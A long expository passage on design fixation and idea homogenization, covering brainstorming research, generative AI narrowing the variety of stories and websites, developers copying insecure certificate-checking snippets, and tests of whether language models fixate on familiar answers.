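Fear of judgement is harder to separate from fixation because it too can leave a group with safe, ordinary ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* notes that junior employees may be especially likely to censor themselves around senior colleagues. Anonymity should help people share odd ideas they have been holding back, but it won't help if those ideas never came to mind. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* notes that exchanging ideas in writing or by computer can remove the effects of social inhibition. If a group working this way still covers few categories,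 it is more likely to be fixated.

### When other people's ideas help

The partner in Kohn and Smith's study posted only common ideas, which made fixation likely. In *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups* (2002), by contrast, seeing colleagues' ideas generally helped because people moved on to a new category faster. For example, someone who has run out of ideas about campus food doesn't have to search for another topic if a colleague has just mentioned libraries.

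Exchanging ideas helps people think of new ones only if they pay attention to each other's ideas and those ideas come from different categories. Twenty suggestions about buses, for example, give a person only one new category to explore. Groups whose members know different things should therefore gain more from an exchange than groups whose members would all have started with the same ideas.

Groups can also be better at combining ideas. Kohn, Paulus and Choi (2011) gave people existing ideas to combine. The British Psychological Society reports that judges rated groups' combinations of rare ideas as more novel and feasible than those of people working alone, and groups' combinations of common ideas as having more impact. Because the participants were given the ideas, this doesn't contradict the finding that exchanging ideas narrows the search for them.

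In *Structuring Electronic Brainstorming Tasks to Improve Group Creativity*, Van Eeckhout, Michinov and Le Rudulier report an experiment in which members of computer-based groups built on each other's ideas more when they took turns than when they contributed freely. Taking turns is useful to a team that wants to develop a few ideas in depth, which is also when Fradera recommends interaction.

To get more varied ideas, Fradera recommends that people think alone before bringing their ideas to the group. *Innovating with Generative AI* proposes a similar process in which everyone writes privately, the ideas are pooled anonymously, and the group reviews them in a structured way. For example, four people designing a cup might each write for fifteen minutes before anyone speaks. By the time one of them mentions a lid, the others have already written down ideas that hearing about it might have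 blocked.

Working separately helps less if everyone has already seen the same examples. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* observes that adding people to a nominal group, whose members work separately and then pool their ideas, has a greater effect when they have not seen examples beforehand. Four designers who each consult the same chatbot before they start may therefore produce similar ideas even if they never talk to each other.

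### Better stories that resemble each other

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) tested whether a chatbot's ideas can stimulate a person's own, as a colleague's can. Seventy-five people, nearly all informatics students, had ten minutes to think of ways to reduce food waste. Some could request ideas from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and copy the ones they liked into their lists. They listed more ideas than people working alone, and their ideas were more varied, novel and valuable. But when the researchers counted only the ideas people had thought of themselves, those with the model did no better. The improvement came from the model's ideas, so it matters whether the model gives different people different ideas.

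In the best-known experiment on this question, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, a second could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88 per cent did so at least once. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had access to AI.

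Readers rated the stories 5 per cent higher for novelty when writers could get one AI idea and 8 per cent higher when they could get five. Novelty here means how original a story seemed to a reader, not how rare it was in the whole set. Ratings for usefulness, which covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book, rose by 4 and 9 per cent. Less creative writers gained most, while those who had scored high on a creativity test (naming ten words as different from each other as possible) gained almost nothing.

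Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by using a language model to turn each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then scored, from 0 to 100, how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. Stories written with one AI idea scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories, and those written with up to five scored 0.72 points higher.

Scores in the unaided group spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) quotes the percentages as rises in the similarity score itself, which makes the effect sound far larger than it was.

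The similarity probably came from writers drawing on the AI ideas they had seen. Stories by people who had seen an AI idea were about 4 points closer to that idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Doshi and Hauser compare the outcome to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by asking the AI, but together the writers produce a narrower range of stories.

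### How every design can improve while the set narrows

Suppose five designers each draw one spill-proof cup, first alone and then with ideas from the same AI system. Raters score each cup's quality out of 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Designer | Cup drawn alone | Quality | Cup drawn with AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weighted base | 5 | Slit lid | 7 |
| B | Slit lid | 6 | Slit lid | 8 |
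| C | Suction foot | 4 | Slit lid | 7 |
| D | Soft pouch | 3 | Weighted base | 6 |
| E | Inner sponge | 4 | Weighted base | 6 |

Every designer improves, and average quality rises from 4.4 to 6.8. But the set now contains two kinds of cup instead of five, so average novelty, by the formula used earlier (1 − c/N), falls from 0.80 to 0.48.

Researchers often summarise the variety of a set as an effective number of kinds:

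effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The effective number of kinds in a set of ideas is 1/Σp², where each p is the share of the set that belongs to one kind. Five equally common kinds give 1/(5 × 0.2²), or 5. Three slit lids and two weighted bases give 1/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 1.9, which is slightly less than 2 because the two kinds are not equally common.

A client who needs only one cup is better off with the AI set, since its best cup scores 8 instead of 6. The loss of variety matters if the popular idea fails for a reason nobody foresaw. If slit lids turn out to clog with milk foam, three of the five designs fail, and nobody has a pouch or a sponge design to use instead.

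The same trade-off occurs without AI. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes research on design contests, where entries are better on average but less original when designers can see the leading submissions.

### What later studies add

*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI assistance made essays and ideas less diverse. In one of them, by Anderson and colleagues (2024), people who used ChatGPT had more similar ideas than people who used a different creativity tool, which suggests that getting help doesn't necessarily make people's ideas more alike.

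Other results measure how alike a model's own outputs are. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024) found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. People who use a model as an assistant can change or reject its suggestions, so their work may converge much less.

The stage at which people use AI also seems to affect how much their ideas converge. Boussioux and colleagues cite a synthesis in which AI help narrowed the range of ideas when people used it to think of them, but largely did not when they used it to refine their own. An advertising experiment by Chen and Chan (2024), which Wan and Kalman describe, partly supports this. The similarity of people's adverts rose by 60 per cent when AI wrote them and by 32 per cent when it only reviewed them, so writing first may not fully preserve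 variety.

Higher output can make up for some of the loss. Boussioux and colleagues also describe Zhou and colleagues' (2025) study of an online art platform. The average piece became less novel with AI, but artists who used it made so many more pieces that they contributed more novel work in total.

The most direct challenge comes from code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) measured similarity in the text of the code separately from similarity in its approach. Submissions to the same contest had become more alike in their text, but he found no evidence that they had become more alike in approach. Two programs can share variable names and layout and still solve a problem in different ways.

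Burtch argues that most research on homogenization doesn't separate language from ideas. This objection applies to Doshi and Hauser, whose similarity score could reflect shared phrasing as well as shared plots. But code contests may be unusual, because contestants compete on measurable results and so have a strong incentive to look for a better method, which the story writers didn't have.

### Seventy-three websites

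*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research treats AI as an assistant to a person who does the main work. Website builders such as Lovable instead turn a plain description into a finished site. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 sites that graduate students made for a course. Each student built a site for a different real business, and the grading rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look. The course recommended Lovable but allowed other AI tools.

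The researchers used an image model to compare screenshots of the sites and score their similarity out of 100. The average pair of sites scored 23, but the median site's closest match scored 49. By a measure similar to the effective number in the cup example, the 73 sites amounted to about 12 designs. The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. The researchers could sort 64 of the sites into six styles, although other reasonable settings gave three to twelve styles.

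The study has no comparison group, so it can't establish that AI reduced 73 designs to 12, or how much the tool added to the similarity. Sites for small businesses look alike however people make them. Goree and colleagues (2021) found that websites had grown more similar after 2007, long before these tools existed, and attributed this partly to shared code libraries and the demands of mobile phones. The students also had the same teacher, lectures and assignment. Boussioux and colleagues plan to compare the sites with others from design agencies and template services.

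A person who makes one of these sites may not know how much it resembles the others. Students' satisfaction and sense of control were unrelated to how distinctive their sites were. According to *Design Theater* (2026), AI design tools also often explain similar designs as if each were tailored to its setting.

### Whether different prompts restore variety

If AI ideas make people's work alike because everyone receives similar ideas, varying the ideas should make the work less alike. Wan and Kalman tested this by changing Doshi and Hauser's experiment. They first ran one of the original prompts 30 times, and the resulting plots were very similar, averaging 91 out of 100 for similarity. They then had one model describe ten imaginary authors, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and asked another for 30 plots in the style of each. The similarity between plots in different authors' styles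 averaged 83.

People who received these plots wrote stories as diverse as those of people who received none, and there was some evidence that a single plot made the stories more diverse. Wan and Kalman deliberately changed the conditions, so their failure to find the original effect doesn't show that the original result was wrong. They also used a newer model as well as personas. A group of writers given plots from the original prompt would have shown how much the personas contributed.

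Personas have a more limited effect in visual design. In *FocusGen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) created simulated people with backgrounds and tastes and had each one direct its own images. The images were more varied than those from a generic assistant, but less varied than those based on the preferences of comparable groups of real people.

Using a different AI system may not make ideas much more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different language models often give highly similar answers to open-ended questions. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes research in which instructions to be bold made individual answers slightly more original but left them similar to one another. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choices made the answers more varied, but they soon became nonsense.

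Shin, Lee and Gao (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, propose "productive friction" as a different remedy for website builders. The tool would slow people down where they might otherwise accept a default, and encourage them to question it. A café owner might have to choose between three quite different layouts before seeing a finished page. If every café owner saw the same three layouts, their sites could still end up similar, so the choices would have to vary between users.

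## How developers inherit security flaws from example code

Programmers copy from each other far more openly than designers do in most fixation experiments. When a program fails, a developer often pastes the error message into a search engine. She finds the same problem on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and copies a few lines of code (a snippet) into her program. This usually saves time and does no harm, but if the snippet has a security flaw, her users get the flaw too.

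### A snippet that switches off a check

When a banking app connects to the bank's server, the server sends a certificate. This is a statement, signed by a recognised authority, that a particular encryption key belongs to the bank's domain name. The app should check the signature and the name before it sends a password. If it doesn't, someone who controls the wifi in a café can pose as the bank by sending their own certificate, then read everything the customer types.

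Developers tend to notice an app's certificate check only when it blocks a connection. A test server often has a certificate that no authority has signed, or one for a different name, so the app refuses to connect. A developer who searches for the error message may find a snippet that replaces the TrustManager, the part of an Android app that checks certificates, with one whose functions are empty. A TrustManager rejects a certificate by raising an error, and an empty function never raises one, so an app that uses the snippet accepts every certificate.

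Once a developer pastes in the snippet that accepts every certificate, the error message disappears and the data arrive. The connection is still encrypted, but the app no longer verifies who is at the other end. The app works normally until someone attacks it. Ordinary tests miss the flaw because they connect to the right server, where the app behaves exactly like one that checks certificates. On the test server, the snippet even makes a failing test pass. To catch the flaw, a tester would have to offer the app a forged certificate and check that the app refuses it.

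### Tracing snippets into apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million free Android apps for insecure snippets from Stack Overflow. They collected the site's Android posts up to March 2016 and kept about 4,000 snippets that used a security library. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of these as secure or insecure, and a program trained on their labels classified 1,161 snippets in the whole set, about 30 per cent, as insecure. The researchers then used other software to search the apps for code with the same structure as the snippets.

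About 15 per cent of the apps (196,403) contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of these, 180,388 apps, contained the same one, a version of the empty TrustManager. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4 per cent of all the apps.

That snippet's origin is also the hardest to establish. For most code, the researchers required a close match in structure and the same function names and constants. Empty functions have no structure to compare, so for the TrustManager they checked only that the functions were empty and had the right names. But Java, the language of these apps, requires those names in every TrustManager of this type, so an empty one that a developer wrote without looking anything up would also count as a match. In the terms of the design experiments, the study measures how often features are repeated but has no control group.

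Surprisingly, insecure certificate-handling code from Stack Overflow questions turned up in 182,659 apps, while such code from answers turned up in only 22,040. People who ask for help often post the code they are already using, so some of these snippets may have been widespread before anyone posted them. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third source could have supplied both Stack Overflow and the apps. They consider this unlikely, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. But a common problem would also produce that pattern, because more people would view the page and more developers would use the same bad solution. The study is good evidence that this flaw was common in finished apps, but weaker evidence that developers copied it from Stack Overflow.

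### Code that works and code that is safe

An experiment can show a source's effect because the researchers decide who uses it. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) report one in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, first published as a conference paper in 2016. They gave 54 people with Android programming experience, most of them students, four tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server whose certificate had the wrong name, a problem that leads people to use the empty TrustManager. The instructions did not mention security.

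One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth could use anything. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

| Source | Working solutions | Of these, secure | Of these, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
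| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |

The percentages support the usual summary of this result, that Stack Overflow leads to less secure code, and the differences from the official documentation and from the books are both significant. But the Stack Overflow and documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure solutions, while the documentation group more often had nothing that worked.

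At work, the developers who failed would have kept looking for a solution, because a company can't ship an app that doesn't connect. The free-choice group suggests they would have turned to Stack Overflow. Everyone in that group opened the official documentation, but as the time limit approached they often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet. Code can be both functional and secure. Developers who used books produced about as many working solutions as the Stack Overflow group and 50% more secure ones, but only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

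Some of the insecure code reflects the examples participants found. They visited 41 relevant Stack Overflow discussions, 20 of which contained code they could paste. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten included a warning about the risk. The 14 current or recent professional programmers completed more tasks than the other participants, but their working solutions were no more likely to be secure.

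### What happens when someone asks for security

Developers also write insecure code when they have no bad example to copy. A website should store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse, because anyone who steals a database of plain-text passwords can read them. It should also mix in a random value called a salt so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

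In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues had 20 computer science students write the registration page of a social network. The students had up to a day and could use the internet freely. Half of them were told to store the passwords securely. Of these ten, seven at least hashed the passwords, and four followed good practice throughout. The other ten all stored the passwords as plain text.

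Across this study and its follow-up, 12 of the 20 students who had been asked for security provided some, compared with none of the 20 who had not been asked. All 12 had copied and pasted code to do it. The link between copying and security partly reflects which students looked for security code in the first place, but it is a useful corrective to the Android studies because copying was how these students got secure code into their programs.

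Many of the students said they would have taken more care for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up company and hired 43 freelance developers for a similar job. As with the students, asking for security made a significant difference, but the researchers detected no effect from offering €200 instead of €100. The Register (2019) reports that 16 of the freelancers submitted code copied from the internet.

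In *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020), freelancers knew they were taking part in research. Of those asked for security, 15 of 22 (68 per cent) submitted secure code, compared with 5 of 21 (24 per cent) of those not asked. The request had a larger effect than most warnings have had in design experiments. By accident, the project files sent to the first 17 freelancers already loaded two security libraries. This could have served as a hint, but none of those who got these files without a request for security acted on it.

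### Whether this is fixation

A developer who copies an insecure snippet may not be showing design fixation, despite the close resemblance to a student who copies a leaky straw. Design fixation is unintended, and it limits the other solutions a person produces. Insecure copying has several more ordinary explanations, and each predicts that a different change would lead the developer to write the secure version.

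| Why she used the insecure code | What should lead her to the secure version |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know how to write a secure version | Instruction, but not a mere reminder |
| She doesn't think security is part of the job | A request for it |
| She is short of time | A longer deadline |
| She trusts the source | Evidence that the source is unreliable |
| The snippet keeps other solutions from coming to mind | Never having seen the snippet, or forgetting it |

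There is evidence for most of the ordinary explanations for insecure code. Some freelancers lacked knowledge and thought they could protect passwords with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Several people in the Android experiment who had only books or official documentation could explain the secure solution but couldn't turn it into working code. Others ran short of time. One Stack Overflow user said "I know this is a very bad idea" and pasted the snippet anyway, which doesn't count as fixation because the choice was deliberate.

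In the password study, five students had a framework with built-in password hashing and weren't asked for security. All five could explain hashing well when interviewed, but they didn't connect their knowledge or the framework's hashing with the task, or they assumed security was somebody else's job. In a pilot for the same study, some students who had stored passwords in plain text went back and added secure storage after reading survey questions about it, so ignorance or a blocked memory can't have been much of an obstacle for them.

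The closest thing to fixation in these studies is the use of MD5, an old hash function that attackers can now compute extremely fast. One student who had been asked for security chose MD5 because he had used it before, and another said he would have done the same if nobody had asked for security. This looks like Einstellung, but the first student may not have known that he needed anything better, because he believed that MD5 with a complicated salt was "pretty secure".

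Researchers could test for fixation by recruiting developers who have shown they can write the secure version. All of them would have plenty of time and be told clearly that the app must resist attacks. One group would see a working but insecure snippet, and a control group would see none. Missing knowledge, time pressure and an unclear brief could not explain a difference between these groups. Developers might still copy the snippet because they trust it, so a third group would see the same snippet with a note that it came from a beginner.

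If people who saw the snippet still wrote fewer secure solutions than the control group, however it was labelled, the snippet probably kept them from thinking of alternatives. Asking everyone to list other ways to solve the problem would also help, because fixation should shorten the lists. The Android experiment recorded people's searches, the pages they visited and what they said as they worked, and the password studies added interviews or surveys. These records show some of what developers considered, but none of the studies varied only whether a developer saw an insecure snippet, so they can't show whether seeing one kept other solutions from coming to mind. On present evidence, developers copy insecure code mostly because they lack knowledge or time or have other priorities, and fixation may or may not contribute.

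### Changing what developers copy

Warning comments beneath a snippet seem to do little to stop it spreading. In the Stack Overflow study, insecure snippets with security warnings, including the empty TrustManager, were still heavily used and appeared in more apps than those without. This is probably because popular posts attract both more warnings and more copying. Insecure answers with a warning had about 16,500 views on average, compared with about 10,000 for those without.

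Warnings may work better if developers see them while using the code. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an experiment by Gorski and colleagues in which 53 programmers worked with a security library that gave some of them a warning with advice. Of those who saw the warning, 73 per cent improved their insecure code. Some would have revised their code without it, so its effect must be smaller than that figure suggests. The result still fits the earlier finding that warnings work best when they specify what to change.

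Safer defaults have helped only developers who were already looking for security. Spring, one of the two frameworks in the student experiments, includes a tool that hashes a password and chooses suitable settings. Nearly everyone who added security with Spring scored 6 out of 7, while scores with the other framework ranged from 2 to 6. But no student used the tool successfully unless asked for security. According to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), security libraries generally make password storage an optional feature, and developers who haven't thought about security won't look for it. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework that stored passwords securely unless the developer turned this off, and found none.

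Certificate checking shows the limit of safe defaults, because developers can turn them off. Android apps check certificates by default, but developers use an empty TrustManager to disable the check when it causes an error. They need a safer way to get past the error, such as making the app accept only the test server's certificate. A snippet that does this would be about as easy to paste as the insecure one.

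Acar and colleagues recommend adding secure snippets like this to the official documentation, and choosing them by studying the problems people bring to Stack Overflow. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, consider moving secure examples up the search results. Both proposals are meant to improve the examples developers find first, on the assumption that developers will copy something. This seems more promising than telling them not to copy, since the students' secure solutions were copied too.

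### AI coding assistants

AI coding assistants give developers code they would otherwise have to search for. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared people who did several security-related programming tasks with an assistant to people who did them without one. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure, which makes them less likely to look for flaws.

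Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, found a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that people who wrote C code with an assistant in that experiment produced about 10 per cent more security bugs than a control group. The two experiments used different tasks, and an assistant may lead to more security bugs in some kinds of program than in others.

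The same paper cites a 2023 replication in which 27 per cent of an assistant's suggestions were insecure, down from 37 per cent in the original test. These figures cover suggestions, not finished programs. They also have no human baseline, so they can't show whether a developer would have written more secure code alone. All these results come from assistants available by early 2024, and coding models have changed so much since then that the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

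Assistants can also introduce a flaw that no example contained. The security researcher Lanyado found that assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes a malicious package under the invented name, a developer who follows the recommendation will install it.

A flaw may also come from the developer's own project. Assistants often receive nearby code with a request so that their suggestions will match it. If that code contains an empty TrustManager, it acts as a prompt example, and the assistant may produce another one for the next connection. Researchers could measure this by making two copies of a project that differ only in whether the existing code checks certificates, then requesting the same new feature many times in each. If, say, 40 per cent of the new connections skipped the check in the flawed copy and 10 per cent did in the sound copy,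 repetition above baseline would be 30 percentage points.

Such a result would need careful interpretation, because developers usually want new code to match the old. An assistant is supposed to follow a project's naming and layout, and it may treat the missing check as another project convention. Repeating the test with an explicit instruction to check certificates would rule out that explanation if the check were still missing, much as the ban on straws did in the coffee cup experiment.

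## Whether human fixation predicts how language models copy examples

People and language models get from an example to an answer in different ways, so each finding about human fixation needs to be tested separately on models. If a coding assistant copied a flaw from a prompt example for the same reasons that a student copies a straw from an example design, we could use three decades of experiments on people to predict how models respond to examples and to decide what to do about it.

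### How a model uses an example

A prompt with examples is one continuous text. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) writes it as a formula, which in simplified form is:

prompt = I ⊕ T₁ ⊕ T₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Tₖ ⊕ Q

Here I is the instruction, each T is an example, Q is the new question, and ⊕ means that one piece of text follows another. When k is 0, the prompt contains only the instruction and the question, and is the model's equivalent of the control group.

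The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it uses attention, a calculation that weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current position and carries information forward from them. The model then scores every token that could come next and usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

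Attention can copy text directly from an example. Suppose the example cup has the line "Drinking part: bent straw", and the model has just produced "Drinking part:" for its own cup. Components called induction heads find the earlier "Drinking part:" and make "bent straw" more likely to come next. Training encourages this because patterns in ordinary text usually continue, as when a recipe book keeps the same layout on every page or a story repeats a character's name.

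The formula that turns scores into chances looks very like the one for memory blocking:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

zᵢ is the score of option i, n is the number of options, and exp(z) means 2.718 to the power z. If four ways of drinking from a cup, one of them a straw, all score 0, each has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. If an example adds 1.5 to the straw's score, its chance rises to 60 per cent and the others fall to 13 per cent each. Any system that chooses among options by their relative strength will behave this way, so this isn't evidence that models and people share a mechanism.

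A designer who has put an example drawing away relies on a fading memory of it. A language model has access to an example for as long as it is in the prompt, and the example has no effect once it is deleted. The closest human equivalent to an example in a prompt is an experiment that leaves the example in view, though people still have to recall their other ideas.

Models also learn when not to copy. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested small research models called Pythia on sentences that mention one name twice and another once, such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to". The correct next word is the name mentioned once, here "Anna". Partway through training, three of the models preferred the correct name in 3 to 15 per cent of sentences, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper's title links this dip to copying that later training suppresses. A fully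 trained model may therefore copy much less than its copying mechanisms would allow.

### Copying the prompt or repeating the training data

A model might give a cup a straw because the example in the prompt has one, or because so many cups in its training data do. Running the same prompt without the example gives a baseline that reflects the model's training.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, mostly studied the baseline, meaning designs made without an example solution. Ten novice designers had 30 minutes to create innovative office chairs, using GPT-4o for the descriptions and the image generator Midjourney for the pictures. The researchers compared the 96 resulting designs with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design award. No prompt included an example solution, so the study can't show whether the models copy one.

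Chen and colleagues extracted keywords about function and appearance from both sets of descriptions, 398 from the Red Dot set and 266 from the ChatGPT set. About 78 per cent of the Red Dot keywords appeared only in that set, compared with 68 per cent of the ChatGPT keywords, which they interpret as greater diversity in the human designs. But because 86 keywords appear in both sets, the set with more keywords must have the higher percentage of unique ones. Longer descriptions alone could explain why the Red Dot set had more keywords.

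The pictures are better evidence. On average, two Midjourney chairs differed from each other about 15 per cent less in shape than two Red Dot chairs did, 17 per cent less in colour, but only 2 per cent less in texture. Only two of the 96 Midjourney pictures showed a chair from the front. But award entries are a poor control group, because they come from many designers who presumably had far longer than half an hour and wanted to stand out, whereas the 96 AI designs came from ten people with the same short task.

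In some cases, ChatGPT clearly fell back on its training. When one designer wanted a soft, cosy chair on the theme of clouds, it described sleek, minimalist tech offices, apparently because "cloud" so often refers to computing. In a more ambiguous case, a designer asked for a pet area for someone working from home and kept getting suggestions suited to office chairs. This could be a habit from training, or the model could have been drawing on the earlier conversation about office chairs, which was probably still in its prompt. Asking the same question in a new conversation would have shown which explanation was right.

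*From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a test that rules out help from training. Each prompt uses an invented language with new stems and endings, and the model must produce a combination that none of the examples contains. In one item the correct answer is "glev-ek-dor", and the researchers score "glev-ek-lu" separately as a copy. Design researchers could do something similar by asking for a product that doesn't exist, so that few ready-made solutions are available.

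### Puzzles with a familiar wrong answer

Several groups have given models versions of the puzzles that fixate people. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 494 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Each puzzle has sixteen words that belong in four groups of four, with deliberate red herrings. In one, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street and other gay districts.

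GPT-4 solved at most 7 of the puzzles, while the show's contestants had solved 285. The researchers then swapped groups between puzzles, which removed most of the planned red herrings but kept each group intact. Without any worked examples, GPT-4 solved 59 of the altered puzzles, up from 6 of the originals. The red herrings clearly made the puzzles harder, but GPT-4 still failed to solve 435 after most of the red herrings were gone. Something else must therefore have caused most of the difficulty, and the need for obscure British knowledge is a likely candidate.

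These results are now out of date. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that the best reasoning models got nearly perfect scores on *Connections*, a similar word-grouping puzzle in the *New York Times*.

In a more recent test, reported in *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 familiar riddles, so that the usual answer is wrong. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

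Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 per cent on the real riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5 per cent against 50.5 per cent on the real ones. Looking for a trick caused 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on the altered riddles. The researchers did not test the models with extended reasoning switched on, so the results may overstate the problem for people who use it.

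Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model could do this, the more often it solved the riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. This looks like Einstellung, but produced by training rather than by practice.

However, the researchers compared models that had often memorised the riddles with people who hadn't, because they removed the few trials in which someone already knew the riddle. Einstellung depends on knowing the usual answer, so a fairer comparison would have people learn the 30 riddles before trying the altered versions.

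High scores on ordinary puzzles don't show whether a model avoids fixation, because memorised answers also raise scores. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, solved 74.8 per cent of 255 puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), but those puzzles weren't altered versions of familiar ones. *BrainBench* (2026) does use everyday situations in which the usual answer is wrong, and models averaged 40 per cent on its questions with an unstated physical constraint. For example, it usually makes sense to walk to a nearby place, but not to a car wash if the car needs washing.

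The largest test of this kind, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tests medical diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but changes the decisive evidence, so that a different disease is correct. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 per cent of the original cases correctly. In the altered versions of those cases, it kept the original diagnosis 51.9 per cent of the time, switched to the correct one 29 per cent of the time and gave some other diagnosis in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the original diagnosis in 43 per cent of such cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61 per cent.

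The researchers call this the Einstellung effect, but a simpler explanation is that the models couldn't use the decisive evidence and guessed. The two diseases in each case were chosen to be almost equally likely before anyone considered that evidence, so a model guessing between them would also keep the original diagnosis about half the time. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking which disease the models wrongly favor. Fixation should produce errors mainly towards the more familiar disease, while inability to use the evidence should produce errors in both directions. Four physicians reviewed a sample of the pairs for quality, but the main results include no doctors' diagnoses to compare with the models'.

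None of the prompts for these altered puzzles and cases supply the wrong answer as an example, so they test what models carry over from training. The quiz-show researchers, however, also made a simplified set of puzzles, based on plain categories and synonyms with no red herrings, and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Solved puzzles in the prompt | Solved by GPT-3.5 (of 494) | Solved by GPT-4 (of 494) |
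|---|---|---|
| 0 | 337 | 471 |
| 1 | 320 | 304 |
| 3 | 415 | 279 |
| 5 | 415 | 298 |
| 10 | 428 | 378 |

GPT-4 produced over a third fewer correct solutions when given one example than when given none. If the examples came from the quiz show itself, they would have demonstrated wordplay, such as words that go before "tape", and could have led GPT-4 to take the wrong approach to new puzzles that needed only plain categories. But Alavi Naeini and colleagues used the same randomly chosen examples for every puzzle, so one unlucky choice could have caused much of the drop, and GPT-3.5 did better with three or more examples than with none.

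### Six predictions from people

The human experiments suggest at least six predictions about models. Researchers have tested few of them directly.

People copy incidental features of an example, and there are signs that models do too. In *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024), a team designing a dart launcher with ChatGPT gave it a list of available machines. It often fixated on the last one, so the team had to write "fab lab/maker space" instead. The list wasn't an example solution, though, and the effect may reflect only the machine's position in the prompt. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites research in which changing only the order of the examples changed a model's accuracy.

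*Gödel Test* (2025) reports behavior closer to design fixation. When GPT-5 adapted an existing mathematical proof, it followed the original structure closely, even where another approach might have been more natural. But the test covered only five conjectures, and reusing the structure of a sound proof is often sensible.

Little direct evidence supports the prediction that models copy flaws. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, people who had seen an example design wrote prompts for an image generator. In 44 per cent of cases the images were conceptually similar to the example, and they often contained its features. Users introduced those features by taking words from the brief or writing prompts on the example's theme. The result shows that a person's fixation can carry over into a tool's output, but not that the tool would copy a flaw from an example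 in its own prompt.

Telling people not to copy often does little, but it probably affects models more. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes a comparison of models and people by Deng and colleagues (2026). Instructions to draft short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then expand them made a model's ideas substantially more varied but had almost no effect on the variety of people's ideas. This is probably because developers train models to follow instructions of this kind.

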